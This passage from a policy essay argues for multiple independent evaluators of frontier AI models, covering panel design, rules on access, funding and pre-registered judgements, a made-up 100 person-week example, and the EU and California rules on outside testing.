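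The experts would follow a norm of including "all credible positions" on each question. This is a good norm, but the committee would decide which positions were credible, and an individual expert would have no right to add a dissenting footnote. An advisory council of AI companies could add one if all its members agreed.

Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote all three of these proposals, so their shared focus on balancing scientific rigour against political legitimacy does not come from three separate groups, though it may be sound.

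Bommasani wants NeurIPS to take the lead. It is the largest academic AI conference and drew over 16,000 people in 2024. He distinguishes forming a consensus from producing and synthesising evidence, and argues that nobody was forming a consensus when he wrote, before the UN panel existed. He suggests a standing working group, a special track for AI policy papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

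He also makes the most direct case against parallel work. He writes that parallel efforts usually do no harm but may hinder consensus, because people trying to reach a collective view end up in separate groups. This is a fair point about announcing an agreement, since two bodies that both claimed to speak for science would confuse people. It applies less to finding out whether scientists really agree, which requires asking them before they influence one another. His own surveys could do this if the organisers published both sets of answers. But many attendees work for AI companies, which also provide much of the conference's funding, so thousands of replies could still reflect the views of a few employers.

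The most recent proposal concerns risk models, which break a harm such as a cyber attack into steps, estimate the probability of each and calculate the likely damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build them. The participants expected to need several models and saw this as an advantage. When models with different assumptions disagree, the disagreement shows which assumption matters most. Two models might also give very different figures for annual damage but rank the same safeguards in the same order, and a minister may need only the ranking.

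Some participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body that would synthesise models built by independent groups. They also worried that governments and AI companies would press it to play down the risks, as they believed some governments had done with the IPCC.

The risk models would have to be independent in their inputs as well as their structure. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare, so some modellers have begun asking language models for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. If five groups consulted the same language model, their risk models could all share its mistakes, even if every equation differed.

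### Rules for access, testing and money

Nine rules would do more to protect separate lines of evidence. Most have precedents in other fields, and all of them can fail.

The body that synthesises the evidence should not run its own tests. If it did, it would have to weigh its own results against other people's, and developers could treat its test as the official one. The IPCC runs no climate models, and Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* describes a similar restriction on the UN panel, which synthesises and analyses existing research. The drawback is that reviewers have to wait for others to fill gaps in the evidence. The separation would fail if the panel recommended particular tests and funders paid for nothing else.

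At least two evaluators should receive the same version of a model for the same period, and the developer should not choose both. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. This is only a partial precedent, because the institutes worked together and not in parallel. A second evaluator takes up the developer's staff time and adds another place from which secrets could leak. The rule achieves little if both evaluators get only a few days with the model.

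National funding should run for several years, and the minister who pays should not decide what the institute concludes. A legal duty to produce an assessment is not enough. In 2025 the American government dismissed the people working on a climate report that the law still required. However, guaranteed money can keep a weak institute open, and it can be wasted if every institute spends it on subjects that the panel has just covered. Reserving a share for questions that others have dropped would guard against this duplication. It would also guard against researchers agreeing too early, as they can in Zollman's model of research.

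### Rules for testing and judging

Each institute should run a common core of tests alongside its own research. Climate modellers have worked this way for decades, and the three institutes that ran the same mathematics benchmark in 2024 found a mistake that none would have noticed alone. Core tests take time from other work, and they lose value once developers train models on them. The greater danger is that the core grows every year because nobody wants to remove a test. A fixed limit on the core's share of testing time and an expiry date for each test would help prevent this.

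Each team should deposit its conclusion, a probability and its reasons with a third party before it sees any other team's judgement. The third party would then release all the judgements together. American and European medicines regulators do something similar when each assesses a planned trial before they discuss it. Waiting for the joint release delays findings by days or weeks, so a team that finds an immediate danger should be free to warn people at once. The rule also depends on people not discussing their results informally, which is hard to enforce in a field where many researchers know each other.

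On the most important questions, a synthesis should have two lead assessors from different countries, like the rapporteurs who review medicines for the European Medicines Agency. Each would read the evidence and write a first draft separately. This doubles the slowest part of the work, so an AI panel might reserve it for two or three questions a year. When staff were short, the European agency reduced its second report to a critique of the first, and a busy panel would be tempted to do the same. Nationality is also only a rough guide to how people think, since two assessors from different countries who trained in the same laboratory may differ less than two from the same country who use different methods.

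### Rules for what readers can see

Dissents should appear in the summary, next to the conclusions they dispute. The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq placed an important objection in an annex, where few people read it. A useful dissent includes a probability, a reason, and an observation that could settle the matter. Printing dissents makes a summary longer and lets members use them to attract attention. A lack of dissents may mean only that members fear for their jobs or friendships, so the panel should accept anonymous ones.

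Every major claim should come with a record of who ran the test, who paid for it, and which model version, tasks and grader it used. Readers could then see when five citations lead back to one experiment. Climate scientists had to work out from old documentation which of their models were derived from which, and this took far more work than keeping a record would have. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar register for the assumptions behind risk models, so that people know which estimates to revise when an assumption fails. Such records are tedious to keep, and they will have gaps wherever a company claims confidentiality.

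The last rule is to measure regularly how much the evaluators overlap. Pennell and Reichler did this for climate models by comparing the models' errors, but AI evaluators rarely know the right answer. They can instead use a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model and a second finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If its 15 flaws are also half of the total, the model has about 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

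This estimate assumes that the flaws the first team found are no easier for the second team to find than the others. If both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, the total number of flaws is more than 30. A large overlap can therefore mean either that few flaws remain or that both teams miss the same ones. Planting flaws in a test model would help to distinguish these cases, but it needs funding, and the planted flaws may be unlike real ones. If funders began to reward low overlap, institutes might adopt poor methods just to look different.

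### Three ways to spend 100 person-weeks

A made-up example shows how some of these rules interact. Suppose a group of governments has 100 person-weeks to search an AI model for hazards. It can fund one team, five separate teams of 20 person-weeks each, or five teams that also run a common core. The example assumes that:

- each team spends 5 weeks on set-up;
- one hazard in ten is invisible to everyone, and any one approach can reveal 60% of the others;
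- each of the five teams uses a different approach, and what one can reveal is unrelated to what the others can;
- a team that spends w weeks on an approach finds a hazard that the approach can reveal with probability 1 − e^(−w/10);
- each team has a 10% chance of a set-up fault that makes its search useless;
- the common core takes 5 weeks per team and finds no new hazards, but comparing its results exposes nine in ten set-up faults in time to fix them.

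| Arrangement | Weeks of searching | Hazards that at least one team finds | Chance that some team publishes faulty results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, one approach | 95 | 49% | 10% |
| Five separate teams | 5 × 15 | 84% | 41% |
| Five teams with a common core | 5 × 10 | 81% | 5% |

The five separate teams find the most hazards, but there is a large chance that one of them publishes false reassurance. The core removes most of that risk and lowers the share of hazards found by about three percentage points. If the core grew from 5 weeks to 12, the teams would find only 51% of hazards, barely more than the single team.

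Most of the advantage comes from using different approaches. Five separate teams that all used the same approach would find 54%. A single team that divided its 95 weeks equally among all five approaches would find 79% on average, nearly as many as five separate teams using different approaches. But that average includes a 10% chance that one set-up fault causes the team to find nothing. A single team would also need a director willing to spend four-fifths of the budget on approaches other than the favourite.

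The figures depend on the assumptions, and real approaches overlap more than these do. The example also leaves out false alarms, which increase with the number of teams.

### Scarce experts, secrets and burdens

The most serious practical objection to parallel research is that there aren't enough qualified people. Ho and colleagues called safety talent very scarce in 2023, and Pouget and colleagues feared that hosting a report could take staff from institutes' core work. If dividing the experts left each team too weak to use its approach well, one large team would be better. In the example, the five separate teams lose their advantage over a single team with five approaches if each approach reveals less than about 49% of the visible hazards instead of 60%. Governments with few experts should therefore duplicate work only where missing a hazard would be very harmful, and let one team handle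 the rest.

Secrecy limits who can take part. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals under which private firms would run routine tests and public bodies with security clearance would examine a model's inner workings. An institute might get such deep access only to models from its own country, so other institutes would have to rely on its results, leaving every other government with a single assessment of the most dangerous capabilities. The host country could reduce this problem by giving security clearance to two teams that do not share managers or methods. The workshop participants favoured publishing risk models in tiers, with the main insights available to a wide audience and the detailed scenarios, parameters or structure available only to trusted technical bodies.

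Developers will object to answering the same questions several times. They could prepare one secure environment and one set of documents for all evaluators, who would run their own tests. This would save developers work without making the tests alike, although a fault in the shared environment would affect all of them. Requiring a second evaluator only for the most capable models would reduce the burden further.

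A government with several reports can quote the one it likes best. It could limit its freedom to do this by announcing in advance how it will combine the results. For example, it could commit to running a further test if either of two evaluators gives a warning. It could still ignore the warning, but it would be breaking a public commitment.

Countries without an institute gain least from these rules. The panel's July report, as quoted by The Indian Express, described the institutions that could assess AI independently as "embryonic". Scholefield and colleagues report a recommendation for regional institutes, which would let several countries share the cost of one team. A regional institute could specialise in hazards that richer countries overlook, such as fraud in local languages. If it began with borrowed tasks and software, however, it would join the network before it contributed any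 new evidence.

### What laws and promises secure

The EU's arrangements offer more support for parallel research than any others now in place. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company searched for an evaluator and couldn't find one. The code sets no minimum number of evaluators.

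Jackson and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. This allows developers to use different methods, but they could also all adopt the same weak one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with a new model. It does not require an audit, so a company that used no outside evaluator could comply by saying so.

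Developers have also promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it, which a tester with a few days' access cannot do. But a voluntary promise can lapse, and evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions.

None of these arrangements guarantees that two evaluators will test the same model. If a developer signs the EU code, both its own contractor and the Commission might test its model, but the Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model. Lawmakers could guarantee a second test by requiring two outside evaluations of the most capable models and letting a public body choose at least one of the evaluators. If the developer chose and paid for both, it could pick two firms that use the same tests.
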